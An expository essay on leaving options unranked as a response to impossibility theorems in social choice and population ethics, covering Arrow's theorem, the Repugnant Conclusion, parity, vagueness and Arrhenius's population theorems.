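# Incomplete rankings and incomparability as responses to impossibility theorems in ethics and social choice

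## What it means to leave two options unranked

An impossibility theorem proves that several conditions, each reasonable on its own, cannot all hold. Two fields have produced many such theorems about ranking outcomes from better to worse. Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one collective ranking. Population ethics studies how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Anyone who accepts the proofs has to reject at least one of the conditions. Most people look first at the moral and political ones, but many of the theorems also rely on the structural assumption that, of any two outcomes, either one is better or the two are equally good. Some economists and philosophers drop that assumption and leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

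The economist Kenneth Arrow published the most famous of these theorems in 1951. He looked for a procedure that takes each person's ranking of some options and returns a social ranking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the result, once there are more than two options no procedure meets all five of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
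- Its output is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties.
- It puts one option above another whenever everyone does.
- No single person's strict preferences always prevail.
- The social comparison of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Majority voting can produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose three voters rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

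The standard example in population ethics is the Repugnant Conclusion. Derek Parfit's *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016) describes it as the claim that, for any population of many people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Ranking populations by total welfare implies this conclusion. Ten billion people at a welfare level of 100 have a total of one trillion, and two trillion people at a level of 1 have twice that. Most people want to reject the conclusion, but several theorems prove that no ranking of populations can avoid it while also meeting a short list of other plausible conditions.

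### Four possible verdicts

The comparisons that matter here all come from one relation, "at least as good as". For any two options x and y, we can ask whether x is at least as good as y and whether y is at least as good as x, which gives four possible verdicts.

| Is x at least as good as y? | Is y at least as good as x? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | x is better than y |
| No | Yes | y is better than x |
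| Yes | Yes | x and y are equally good |
| No | No | x and y are unranked |

Completeness requires that, of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other, which rules out the last row. Transitivity requires that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Arrow assumed that both the individual rankings and the social ranking meet these two requirements. In the voting circle above, every pair is ranked, so completeness holds, but transitivity fails. The proposal to leave some pairs unranked keeps transitivity and gives up completeness.

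Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, gives an example of an unranked pair. A man named Ashraf can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh and kill nobody, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. After reflection, Ashraf concludes that neither choice is at least as good as the other. He can still rank many other pairs. For instance, he would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria.

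On Sen's account, Ashraf has answered every question in the table, and two of his answers are "no". Completeness is then an additional premise, and anyone who wants it has to explain why "y is at least as good as x" should follow from "x is not better than y". Sen grants that a complete ranking would be useful for making decisions, but he thinks that offering this as the reason begs the question. This seems right as a point of logic, but it leaves open whether there are substantive grounds for completeness in particular fields. Most economists have assumed that there are.

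Two options can lack a common unit of measurement and still be ranked. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples, Sen remarks, has no trouble choosing a banana. "Unranked" also differs in meaning from "incomparable". The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, reserves "incomparable" for two items between which no positive relation of value holds. "Not better than" is not a positive relation, since it does not specify how the two items compare. Philosophers disagree over whether unranked pairs are incomparable in this sense, related in some fourth way (besides better, worse and equal), vague, or open to permissible disagreement, and "unranked" is neutral between these views.

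Chang adds that any comparison must be made in some respect. Two careers may be incomparable in terms of well-being but comparable in terms of economic security. A claim that two populations are unranked is therefore relative to a particular standard, usually overall goodness.

### Why an unranked pair is not a tie

People say "neither is better" of ties and of unranked pairs alike. The small improvement test separates them. Take two options x and y, neither better than the other, and improve y slightly to get y+. If x and y were equally good, then y+ would have to be better than x. The proof needs only transitivity:

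1. y+ is better than y, and y is at least as good as x, so y+ is at least as good as x.
2. Suppose x were also at least as good as y+. Since y is at least as good as x, y would then be at least as good as y+.
3. That contradicts the starting point that y+ is better than y. So y+ is better than x.

If x and y are equally good, even a slight improvement to y makes it better than x. Suppose that neither x nor y is better than the other, and that y+, a slightly improved version of y, is still not better than x. Then x and y are unranked rather than equally good.

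*Optimization and Maximization*, a set of course slides by David Emmanuel Gray, gives the example of choosing between saving a human life, winning a sum of money and winning a larger sum. The larger sum is better than the smaller, yet a person may judge that neither can be ranked against saving the life. Ashraf's dilemma works the same way. If he regarded the two attacks as exactly equally bad, one more potential victim in the second would make him choose to stop that one. If he is still undecided when the second attack would kill a thousand and one people, he did not regard the two as equally bad.

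The example also shows that being unranked, unlike being equally good, is not transitive. The smaller sum is unranked against the life, and the life against the larger sum, yet the larger sum is better than the smaller. Treating unranked options as ties therefore leads to the false conclusion that the two sums are equally good.

The test's weak point is its first premise, that neither option is better. Someone who suspects that one option is better, but cannot tell which, will not accept it. If a small improvement to one option does not settle the choice, she will take that as evidence only of her own ignorance.

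### Incomplete rankings from sets of complete ones

An incomplete ranking can be built out of complete ones. Start with a set of complete rankings, and count x as at least as good as y only if x stands at least as high as y in every one of them. If x is above y in one ranking and below it in another, the pair is unranked. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, write each complete ranking as a function φ that gives every outcome a number, and collect the functions in a set Φ. Then:

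- x is at least as good as y if and only if φ(x) ≥ φ(y) for every φ in Φ.
- x is better than y if and only if, in addition, φ(x) > φ(y) for at least one φ in Φ.

The resulting ranking is always transitive. If x scores at least as high as y on every function, and y scores at least as high as z on every function, then x scores at least as high as z on every function.

The rankings in the set can belong to different people. Sen imagines that Adam Smith would have wanted more room for markets in a society without slavery than Mary Wollstonecraft would, so their rankings of possible societies differ. But both rank abolition above slavery, so the ranking they share does too.

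The functions in Φ can also represent different objectives. Suppose Φ contains two functions, one giving an option's score on the first objective and the other its score on the second. Consider three options with scores (10,0), (0,10) and (11,0).

- (11,0) is better than (10,0), since it is higher on the first objective and level on the second.
- (10,0) and (0,10) are unranked, since each is higher on one objective.
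- (11,0) and (0,10) are unranked for the same reason.

This is the pattern of the small improvement test, with (11,0) as the improved version of (10,0). Comparing these two also shows why the definition of "better" requires a strict gain on only one function. If it required a gain on all of them, (11,0) would not count as better than (10,0), despite being an obvious improvement, because the two tie on the second objective.

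A set that treats the objectives entirely separately is an extreme case. People usually have a rough idea of how to trade one objective against another. We can model this by making each function a weighted sum, with weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second. An option (a,0) then scores wa, and (0,10) scores 10(1 − w). How much goes unranked depends on which weights are in the set.

| Weights in the set | (10,0) against (0,10) | (11,0) against (0,10) | Values of a for which (a,0) and (0,10) are unranked |
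|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | Equally good | (11,0) is better | None |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | Unranked | (11,0) is better | From about 9.61 to 10.41 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Unranked | Unranked | From about 6.67 to 15 |
| 0 to 1 | Unranked | Unranked | Every value above 0 |

With weights from 0.49 to 0.51, (10,0) and (0,10) are unranked, but (11,0) beats (0,10). The small improvement test therefore works in one direction only. If the improved option fails to win, the original two were not tied, but if it wins, they may still have been unranked. Here, one point was too large an improvement to reveal that, but 0.1 would have been small enough. The table also shows that incompleteness comes in degrees, from leaving only closely balanced options unranked to allowing no trade-offs between the objectives.

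Any transitive ranking in which each option is at least as good as itself can be represented by a set of functions, where x is at least as good as y exactly when every function scores x at least as high as y. For each option z, take the function that gives 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x is at least as good as y, transitivity guarantees that every function that gives y a 1 also gives x a 1. If x is not at least as good as y, the function for z = y gives y a 1 and x a 0. So the existence of such a set doesn't explain why a pair is unranked. The functions may represent the views of real people or different ways of making a vague standard precise, or they may just be a bookkeeping device.

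### Best options and unbeaten options

When some pairs of options are unranked, there may be no best option to choose. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every available option, and maximal if no available option is better. Every optimal option is maximal. Under a complete ranking, every maximal option is also optimal, because if nothing is better than x, then x must be at least as good as everything.

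When the objectives are kept separate and (10,0), (0,10) and (11,0) are all available, (10,0) drops out because (11,0) is better. No option is better than either (11,0) or (0,10), so both are maximal. Neither is at least as good as the other, so neither is optimal and there is no best option.

A maximal option, by contrast, always exists when the options are finite in number and the ranking is transitive. Starting from any option and moving to a better one whenever there is one will lead to a maximal option. Transitivity rules out returning to an earlier option, so with finitely many options the moves must stop at one that nothing beats.

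Sen credits the distinction to Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of French mathematicians, and builds his case on it. He holds that reasoning about a choice can be complete once it has identified a maximal option. His introductory description of two options, "neither of which is judged to be better than the other", is a little loose because it also covers ties, in which both options are optimal. In his retelling, Buridan's ass starved between two haystacks because it insisted on an optimal one. Either haystack was better than starving, and that was reason enough to eat from one.

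### Where the idea comes from

Dropping completeness began as a technical project in economics. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that an agent whose preferences over gambles satisfy a few axioms, including completeness, acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The mathematician Robert Aumann (1962) developed a parallel theory without completeness in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. Like others, it is inaccurate about real people, but he also found it hard to accept as an ideal. One of his theorems was false as stated. In a correction with the same title, Aumann (1964) showed that the theorem holds if either a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, an early form of the set-of-rankings idea, or one of the other assumptions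 is made stronger.

Sen brought incomplete rankings into social choice and ethics, beginning with his 1970 book on collective choice. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he pointed out that people may have to choose while their ranking still has gaps. Some of these gaps would close with more information or thought, and others would remain even after all the thinking was done.

Disagreement over the value of the whole approach starts with how to choose between unranked options. Sen concedes that reasoning alone cannot determine which of several maximal options to take, but he regards this latitude as harmless. Chang reports a widespread belief that if two options are incomparable in the respects that matter, no choice between them can be rationally justified. The impossibility theorems lend some support to both views. Leaving A, B and C unranked in the voting example removes the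 circle, but the three voters still have to end up with one of them. If a vast population of barely good lives is unranked against a smaller, flourishing one, nobody has to call the larger population better, but a government whose policies affect how many people are born will still bring about one population or another. It remains open whether the gap in the ranking removes the conflict or passes it to whoever must choose.

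## Why a pair may be unranked: incomparability, parity, vagueness and permissible disagreement

The small improvement test separates unranked pairs from ties, but it does not show that any unranked pairs exist. For that, someone has to produce two options and defend the judgement that neither is better. The philosophers Ronald de Sousa (in 1974) and Joseph Raz (in 1986) did this, and their argument is still the most influential one in the field, according to Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), a collection of papers on the subject. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, illustrates it with a career as a corporate lawyer (A) and a career as a philosopher (B):

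1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, the same legal career with $1,000 more in salary, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

Premises 2 and 3 rule out a tie, by the small improvement test.

Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner object to premise 2. They suggest that the extra $1,000 may make A better only as a legal career, in which case the argument changes its standard of comparison halfway through. Chang replies that we can instead compare a career in public interest law with one in corporate law, judging both as legal careers. A small raise still need not make the public interest career better than the corporate one. Premises 1 and 3 are harder to defend than premise 2.

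### Knowledge or mere uncertainty

Donald Regan and Christopher Gowans think that we may not know how the options compare, so we are in no position to assert premises 1 and 3. Someone who has no idea which of two sealed jars holds more coins will still have no idea after one more coin is dropped into the left jar, even though either one jar holds more or they hold the same number. If we were ignorant about the options in the same way, we would react to the $1,000 just as we do. This objection is most serious when the options are very different, as they are in the cases people use to support the argument.

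The first of Chang's three replies is a case in which ignorance seems out of the question. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. You know everything relevant, and you have authority over what tastes better to you. Jeff McMahan suggested to her that the memory of the coffee may fade before the tea is finished, so she offers a choice between two dresses that you can see side by side. She admits that a sceptic can grant all this and still insist that we lack such authority over careers or just institutions.

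Chang therefore turns to a philosophy department that is comparing the talent two candidates, Aye and Bea, show in their writing. The committee has read everything, argued about it and consulted experts around the world, and it concludes that neither shows more talent. Chang thinks this careful work gives the committee positive evidence for its verdict. Anyone who says the committee is wrong also has to explain why careful people make the same mistake so often. This reply seems weaker to me than the first would be if it generalised. A committee whose methods could not detect small differences would reach the same verdict about two candidates who differed slightly, so we need some care in speaking of evidence here.

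Her last reply does not use particular cases. She assumes that adding one dollar to the salary of any legal career can never change that career from worse than a given philosophical career to better than it.

1. With enough dollars added the legal career is better, and with enough taken away it is worse.
2. Since no single dollar carries it across, some salary in between makes it neither better nor worse. Call the career at that salary X.
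3. If X and the philosophical career were equally good, fifty cents more would make X better and fifty cents less would make it worse.
4. Those two versions differ by one dollar, which contradicts the starting assumption. So X is unranked against the philosophical career.

The argument is valid, but it resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing a single grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, yet removing enough grains does. Regan could answer that some particular dollar does make the difference and that nobody can know which. The epistemic reply is therefore still available, but it requires exact, undiscoverable facts about how much salary makes up for a life of philosophy.

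### Incomparable options and incommensurable values

Raz took the small improvement argument to show that some options are incomparable. On this account, as stated in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu 2011), x and y are incomparable in some respect if and only if it is false that x is better, false that x is worse, and false that they are equally good.

Raz also called such options "incommensurable", a word many philosophers now apply only to values. Two values are incommensurable if no common scale of units measures both. Boot (2017), in *Problems of Incommensurability*, shows that options can still be easy to compare when the values are incommensurable. Suppose the citizens of one society have basic liberties and enough to live on, while those of another are richer but lack the liberties. No unit measures both liberty and wealth, yet the first society is better if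 basic liberties matter more than extra wealth for people who already have enough. Boot thinks incommensurable values make options hard to compare only when neither value is clearly more important and the differences at stake are significant. For example, a society with much more liberty and trivially less equality is better, other things being equal.

The implication does hold in the other direction. If a single scale measured the overall value of both options, the difference between their values would be a number. Nebel (2015) points out in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* that this number would have to be positive, negative or zero, so one option would be better or the two would be equally good.

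### Parity

Chang accepts the small improvement argument but denies that it establishes incomparability. She holds that some unranked options stand in a fourth positive relation, which she calls parity. Raz's definition excludes this relation, but Chang thinks the definition settles by fiat a question that should be open. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, she imagines someone who recognises only "better" and "worse". He declares two identical bowls of ice cream incomparable in taste because he overlooks the possibility that they are equally good. People who recognise only "better", "worse" and "equally good" may likewise be overlooking a fourth relation.

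Ruth Chang uses her "chaining argument" to show that some unranked options are comparable. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo are unranked in creativity.

1. Imagine a sculptor just like Michelangelo but slightly worse in one respect of creativity, then another slightly worse than that, and so on down to Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor.
2. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable.
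3. Between two very different things, "a small unidimensional difference cannot trigger incomparability where before there was comparability", as Chang puts it.
4. Climbing back up the chain one small step at a time, we find that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo.

Since none of the three standard relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, some other positive relation must.

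The third step is the contentious one. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "is comparable with" is vague, and that the argument exploits its vagueness just as the paradox of the heap exploits the vagueness of "heap". If the expression is precise, a believer in incomparability can say that comparability stops at an exact point in the chain, where the third step is false. The weighted scores in the previous section have such a point. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, (6.6,0) is worse than (0,10), but (6.7,0) is unranked against it. Chang could describe the second pair as on a par, but the scores do not require that description.

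Nebel reaches parity more quickly by assuming that comparability is transitive. For example, Einstein was a greater genius than some musicians, and those musicians are comparable with Bach, so Einstein and Bach are comparable. Nebel acknowledges that few people make this assumption. It implies that any two options that are both better than some third option are comparable, however little they have in common. Someone who already believes in incomparability would have little reason to accept that.

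### Vagueness

John Broome thinks unranked pairs are borderline cases of "better than". His chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's collection relies on supervaluation, a theory of vagueness. On this theory, we can make a vague word precise in several acceptable ways, called sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if false on every sharpening, and otherwise indeterminate.

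If each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 on the first component counts as a sharpening of "better overall", then A = (10,0) is better than B = (0,10) on weights above 0.5 and worse on weights below it. It is therefore indeterminate whether A is better, and likewise for B. But on every weight, A is better, B is better, or they are equally good, so that whole statement is definitely true even though none of its three parts is.

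This also explains the appeal of the small improvement argument. Let A+ be (11,0). Premise 1, that neither A nor B is better, is true only if the weight is exactly 0.5. Premise 3, that A+ is not better than B, is true only if the weight is at most about 0.476. No weight makes both true, so the argument definitely has a false premise. But neither premise is definitely false, which is why each can seem acceptable by itself.

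Broome's main example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied France, who could stay with his mother or leave for Britain to join the Free French. Broome compares staying with increasingly good versions of leaving, from a nearly hopeless journey to a safe one with a great contribution to the war. Staying is definitely better than the worst versions and definitely worse than the best. The versions in between may fall in a "soft" zone, where the comparisons are merely borderline, or a "hard" zone, where leaving is definitely neither better than staying, nor worse, nor equally good. Both incomparability and parity require a hard zone.

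In 1997 Broome argued that there is no hard zone, using what he called the collapsing principle: if y is definitely not better than x, but it is not definite that x is not better than y, then x is definitely better than y.

1. Suppose that there is a hard zone. Above it are versions of leaving that are definitely better than staying.
2. "Better" is vague, so somewhere between the two lies a borderline version, L. It is indeterminate whether L is better than staying.
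3. L is better than the versions in the hard zone, and staying is definitely not better than those. So staying is definitely not better than L.
4. By the collapsing principle, L is definitely better than staying, which contradicts step 2.

Broome defended the principle by comparing it to a pair of scales. He argued that if y is certainly not better than x, while x might count as better than y, then x has an advantage, and the slightest advantage should tip the balance. Chang replied that this is plausible only for values that can be measured in units, as weight can. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, also found the principle dubious.

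Luke Elson then produced a counterexample to the collapsing principle that convinced Broome himself. For his holidays, Elson prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and size makes no further difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, while France may count as better than Ireland. By the collapsing principle, France is therefore definitely better than Ireland, so France must be definitely large. But the same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

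Broome now accepts that the collapsing principle is not true in every case, though he considers the counterexample contrived and notes that it contains no hard zone. He puts more weight on the thought that the case for leaving should grow gradually as the journey gets safer. In a soft zone it grows this way, because more and more sharpenings favour leaving. In a hard zone it doesn't, because every version is definitely not better and definitely not worse. Broome calls this suggestive rather than conclusive, since something other than vagueness might explain the gradation. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the same view of unranked pairs without using the collapsing principle.

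In her own chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Chang raises a different objection. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can settle the matter by stipulating that he is. But if a teacher cannot rank two very different finger paintings and arbitrarily declares Timmy's more beautiful than Tommy's, how the paintings compare is still an open question. Since almost nothing depends on the answer, anxiety about an important decision cannot explain why the question stays open. A defender of vagueness might say that evaluative questions always remain open to further argument. Chang answers that vagueness would then not explain what makes these comparisons hard. The defender does seem to owe us an explanation of why stipulation works for "bald" but not for "more beautiful".

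### Permissible disagreement

Wlodek Rabinowicz defines value relations in terms of the preferences people are required or permitted to have. One option is better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it. Two options are equally good if everyone is required to be indifferent between them. Two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other.

On this view, every premise of the small improvement argument is true of the two careers. One person may prefer law and another philosophy without either making a mistake. Both must prefer the legal career with the extra $1,000 to the same career without it. But someone who strongly prefers philosophy may still prefer it after the raise, so the improved legal career is not better than the philosophical one.

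A person can also have a preference gap, neither preferring one option nor being indifferent. The four possible attitudes to a pair are therefore preferring the first, preferring the second, indifference and a gap. One or more of these may be permissible, which gives 15 combinations, and Andersson and Herlitz count each as a possible value relation. If a gap is the only permissible attitude, the options are incomparable. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, adds vagueness to this model and doubts Broome's claim that vagueness leaves no room for definitely unranked pairs.

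Under this model, each set of complete rankings in the previous section consists of all the permissible preference rankings. Actual disagreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a pair to be unranked, because some permissible rankings may have no adherents and some people's rankings may be mistaken.

Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz have since extended the idea to degrees of commensurability, so that an unranked pair can be more or less close to being ranked. Suppose that all weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are permissible and count equally. Then (10,0) ranks above (0,10) on half of the weights, (11,0) on about 62 per cent and (14,0) on about 92 per cent. All three are unranked against (0,10), but (14,0) is almost better than it. This supplies the gradation that Broome found lacking in a hard zone, without any vagueness. But the percentages depend on counting the weights equally, and it is unclear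 what would justify one way of counting permissible rankings over another.

Broome raises a difficulty about what makes the permissible rankings transitive. If someone may prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, these rankings no longer guarantee that "better than" is transitive. Rabinowicz defines "better than" in terms of permissible preferences, so he cannot appeal to its transitivity to rule out such circles. He answers that to prefer x to y is to favour x more than y, and "more than" cannot run in a circle.

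Joshua Gert, whose work inspired Rabinowicz's account, had tried to explain parity in terms of the standard relations. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang replies that parity is a further relation, and argues that representing values as intervals is incompatible with it.

### Which readings make the ranking incomplete

Whether a hard comparison violates completeness depends on whether one of the three standard relations holds, and the readings disagree about that.

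| Reading | Does one of the three standard relations hold? | Is completeness true? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Yes, but we do not know which | Yes |
| Vagueness (Broome) | Definitely, but it is indeterminate which | Yes, if every sharpening is complete |
| Incomparability (Raz) | No, and no other positive relation does | No |
| Parity (Chang) | No, but a fourth relation does | No |
| Permissible disagreement (Rabinowicz) | No, since opposite preferences are both permissible | No |

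Two options on a par are comparable, but neither is at least as good as the other. A ranking can therefore be incomplete even if every pair of options is comparable.

The entry for vagueness depends on supervaluation. Chang instead describes vagueness as the view that it is neither true nor false that one of the standard relations holds. That description suits theories on which "p or q" is true only if p is true or q is true. On such a theory, completeness would be indeterminate.

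These readings differ in whether they offer a way out of an impossibility theorem. If a theorem shows that no complete ranking meets certain conditions, ignorance offers no escape, because on that reading there is a complete ranking that we don't fully know. Vagueness offers little more if every sharpening is complete. The theorem then applies to each sharpening, so each one violates at least one condition. It is therefore definitely true that some condition fails, though it may be indeterminate which. The theorem's assumption of completeness is false only on the other three readings.

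## How unranked pairs remove a contradiction, and what the removal costs

In 1984 Parfit described the mere addition paradox, a contradiction that arises with only three populations. In the numerical version below, higher numbers stand for better lives, and any number above zero stands for a life worth living.

| Population | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 20 | 200 | 20 |
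| A+ | 10 at 20 and 10 at 8 | 280 | 14 |
| B | 20 at 15 | 300 | 15 |

Three judgements about these populations seem plausible:

- A+ is at least as good as A. Ten people are equally well off in both, and the ten extra people have lives worth living.
- B is better than A+. Both contain twenty people, and B has more welfare and no inequality.
- A is better than B. Everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B.

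If B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then by transitivity B is better than A. That contradicts the judgement that A is better than B.

Some people would readily give up that last judgement, since a life at 15 is still good, but the argument can be repeated. If we add twenty people at 6 to B and then bring everyone to 11, the same reasoning makes the resulting forty people at 11 better than B. After enough rounds, an enormous population of lives barely worth living comes out better than A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

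Some versions of the paradox disappear once we allow unranked pairs. Gustaf Arrhenius's *Future Generations* (2000) opens with an informal version. In the notation used here, it is: B is not worse than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, so B is not worse than A. This inference is valid under a complete ranking, because "not worse than" then amounts to "at least as good as". It is invalid if some pairs may be unranked, as the earlier example of saving a life or winning one of two sums of money shows. The numerical version above does not depend on this inference, so allowing unranked pairs is not enough by itself to escape it.

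### Why one gap is not enough

The cheapest repair would be to leave one pair unranked and keep the other two judgements. Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), proved that this is impossible if the ranking is transitive. For A, A+ and B, we can check each pair in turn:

- Leave A and A+ unranked. A is better than B and B is better than A+, so A is better than A+.
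- Leave A+ and B unranked. A+ is at least as good as A and A is better than B, so A+ is better than B.
- Leave A and B unranked. B is better than A+ and A+ is at least as good as A, so B is better than A.

In each case, the two remaining judgements imply a ranking of the pair we tried to leave unranked, and that ranking reverses the judgement we dropped. The same happens in a longer circle, because the remaining links form a chain between the two options, which implies a ranking by transitivity. We must therefore drop at least two links. Eckersley writes every link as "at least as good as", but a circle of such links is contradictory only if at least one of them is "better than". Otherwise all the options could be equally good.

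We can give up any two of the three judgements, and which two depends on why we think the pairs are unranked. Suppose our set contains two rankings, one by total welfare and one by average welfare. B ranks above A+ on both, so B is better than A+. A has a higher average than A+ and B but a lower total, so it is unranked against each of them. We therefore lose the two judgements that compare populations of different sizes and keep the one that compares populations of the same size. Critical-range views, the subject of a later section, can produce the same pattern. This pattern also fits Eckersley's diagnosis, which traces these contradictions to a conflict between total wellbeing, average wellbeing and the avoidance of suffering.

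Parfit eventually chose a different pair of judgements to give up. As Arrhenius explains in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, he kept the claim that A+ is better than A but denied that B is better than A+. B does better on equality and total welfare, but the best things in people's lives are slightly worse there, so he called the two "imprecisely equally good", or unranked in the terms used here. Parfit also wanted A to be better than Z, the vast population at the end of the sequence. Eckersley's theorem implies that at least two of the steps at which welfare becomes equal must then be between unranked populations. If A+ and B were the only unranked neighbours, A+ would be better than A, A better than Z, and Z better than B, so A+ would be better than B and the two would be ranked after all.

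Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested giving up transitivity instead, which allows all three judgements to stand. But each of the three populations is then worse than another, as Arrhenius (2022) observes in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*. Anyone who thinks that we should bring about an outcome at least as good as every alternative would have to conclude that whatever we do is wrong. Arrhenius also argues that versions of the theorems hold without transitivity, so giving it up would not be enough to avoid them. With the total and average rankings, by contrast, A and B are both maximal, and only A+ is worse than another population.

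### Arrhenius's theorem with four conditions

The judgements about A, A+ and B concern particular populations. Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems that replace them with general conditions. One of the simplest has four, all of which apply when other things are equal:

- Quality: some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
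- Inequality Aversion: take any number of people at a high level, and any two lower levels. If there are enough people at the lowest level, it is at least as good for everyone to be at the middle level instead.
- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the other, then it is better.
- Dominance Addition: making everyone in a population better off, while adding people with lives worth living, does not make the population worse.

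The proof of this result doesn't assume completeness, although Eckersley presents it as an obstacle for complete rankings that incomplete rankings can avoid. Teruji Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (2016) gives a short version that assumes only that the ranking is transitive and that every population is at least as good as itself. Let P be the excellent population that Quality guarantees. For illustration, suppose that P contains ten people at 100 and that a thousand extra people are "enough" for Inequality Aversion.

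| Population | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Q | 10 at 101 and 1,000 at 1 | 2,010 | about 1.99 |
| R | 1,010 at 2 | 2,020 | 2 |
| S | 1,010 at 3 | 3,030 | 3 |

1. By Quality, P is at least as good as S.
2. By Egalitarian Dominance, S is better than R.
3. By Inequality Aversion, R is at least as good as Q.
4. By transitivity, P is better than Q.
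5. But Q is P with everyone better off and a thousand worthwhile lives added, so by Dominance Addition it is not worse than P.

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. The proof never assumes that P and Q, or any other two populations, must be ranked, so giving up completeness while keeping the four conditions unchanged does not remove the contradiction.

The strong form of Quality requires P to be at least as good as S. The weak form requires only that P is not worse than S, so a ranking that leaves the pair unranked satisfies it. Weakening Quality is enough to make the four conditions consistent. We can confirm this with a ranking that leaves two populations unranked when their totals and averages order them differently. S is better than R, and R is better than Q, on both measures. P has the highest average and the lowest total, so it is unranked against all three. Therefore S is not better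 than P, and Q is not worse than P. The result does not depend on these particular numbers, because adding worthwhile lives and improving the rest always raises the total, and an excellent population always has a higher average than a population of barely good lives.

The circle has two unranked links, P–S and P–Q, as Eckersley's theorem requires. Weakening one condition is enough because Arrhenius usually states Dominance Addition in its weak form already. Thomas prefers a strong form, on which Q is at least as good as P. In that case, S is better than R, R is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as P, so S is better than P and even the weak form of Quality fails.

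We could weaken Inequality Aversion instead of Quality, so that R is merely not worse than Q, which is roughly what Parfit did. Weakening Egalitarian Dominance would also restore consistency, but then we could no longer say that the outcome is better because 1,010 people are at 3 rather than 2.

We can also resist the theorem without giving up completeness. Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, points out that Inequality Aversion is doubtful unless we can get from any welfare level to any other in a finite number of slight steps. Suppose that "higher" goods such as autonomy and meaning take priority over any amount of sensual pleasure. Then no number of small gains in pleasure for the worst off would make up for the best off losing autonomy and meaning. Such a ranking can be complete and still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. But we must then accept that no finite series of slight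 steps leads from a wonderful life to a barely good one.

### Whether "not worse" is good enough

The weak form of Quality states that there is some excellent population such that no population of lives barely worth living is better than it. This is exactly the denial of the Repugnant Conclusion, so someone who only wants to avoid that conclusion loses nothing by settling for the weak form.

Eckersley calls the weak form the "uncertain satisfaction" of a condition, as opposed to its violation. On this usage, a ranking violates the requirement that x be at least as good as y only if it ranks y above x. This is somewhat reasonable, because the strong and weak forms are equivalent under a complete ranking, so people who found Quality compelling while assuming completeness may never have asked which form they meant.

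Arrhenius, less generously, describes Parfit's decision to leave A+ and B unranked as a rejection of Inequality Aversion, though he grants that a weaker version survives. Similarly, most people think ten wonderful lives are better than a thousand barely good ones, but the weak form of Quality implies only that the thousand are not better. When Arrhenius wants to capture the stronger belief, he formulates Quality with "better than".

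The weak form of the condition is enough if the condition appealed to us because we thought we must never call the vast population an improvement. But if the reason was that we thought the small population is better, leaving the two unranked is a failure, though a milder one than ranking the vast population higher.

Weak conditions are also very easy to meet. A ranking that leaves every pair of different populations unranked is useless, but it meets the weak form of every condition on the list, including Egalitarian Dominance, because it makes no population worse than any other. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, considers a similarly empty ranking that counts all populations as equally good. That ranking at least fails Egalitarian Dominance, which requires one population to be better than another. We should therefore judge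 an incomplete ranking by which strong conditions it keeps, rather than by how many weak ones it meets.

By that standard, the total and average rankings together are useful for proving consistency but make a bad theory of value. Suppose one person is in agony at −100 and another is added at −50. The total falls from −100 to −150, but the average rises from −100 to −75. The two rankings disagree, so the outcomes are unranked. Adding the second tormented person surely makes things worse, but the theory implies only that it is not an improvement.

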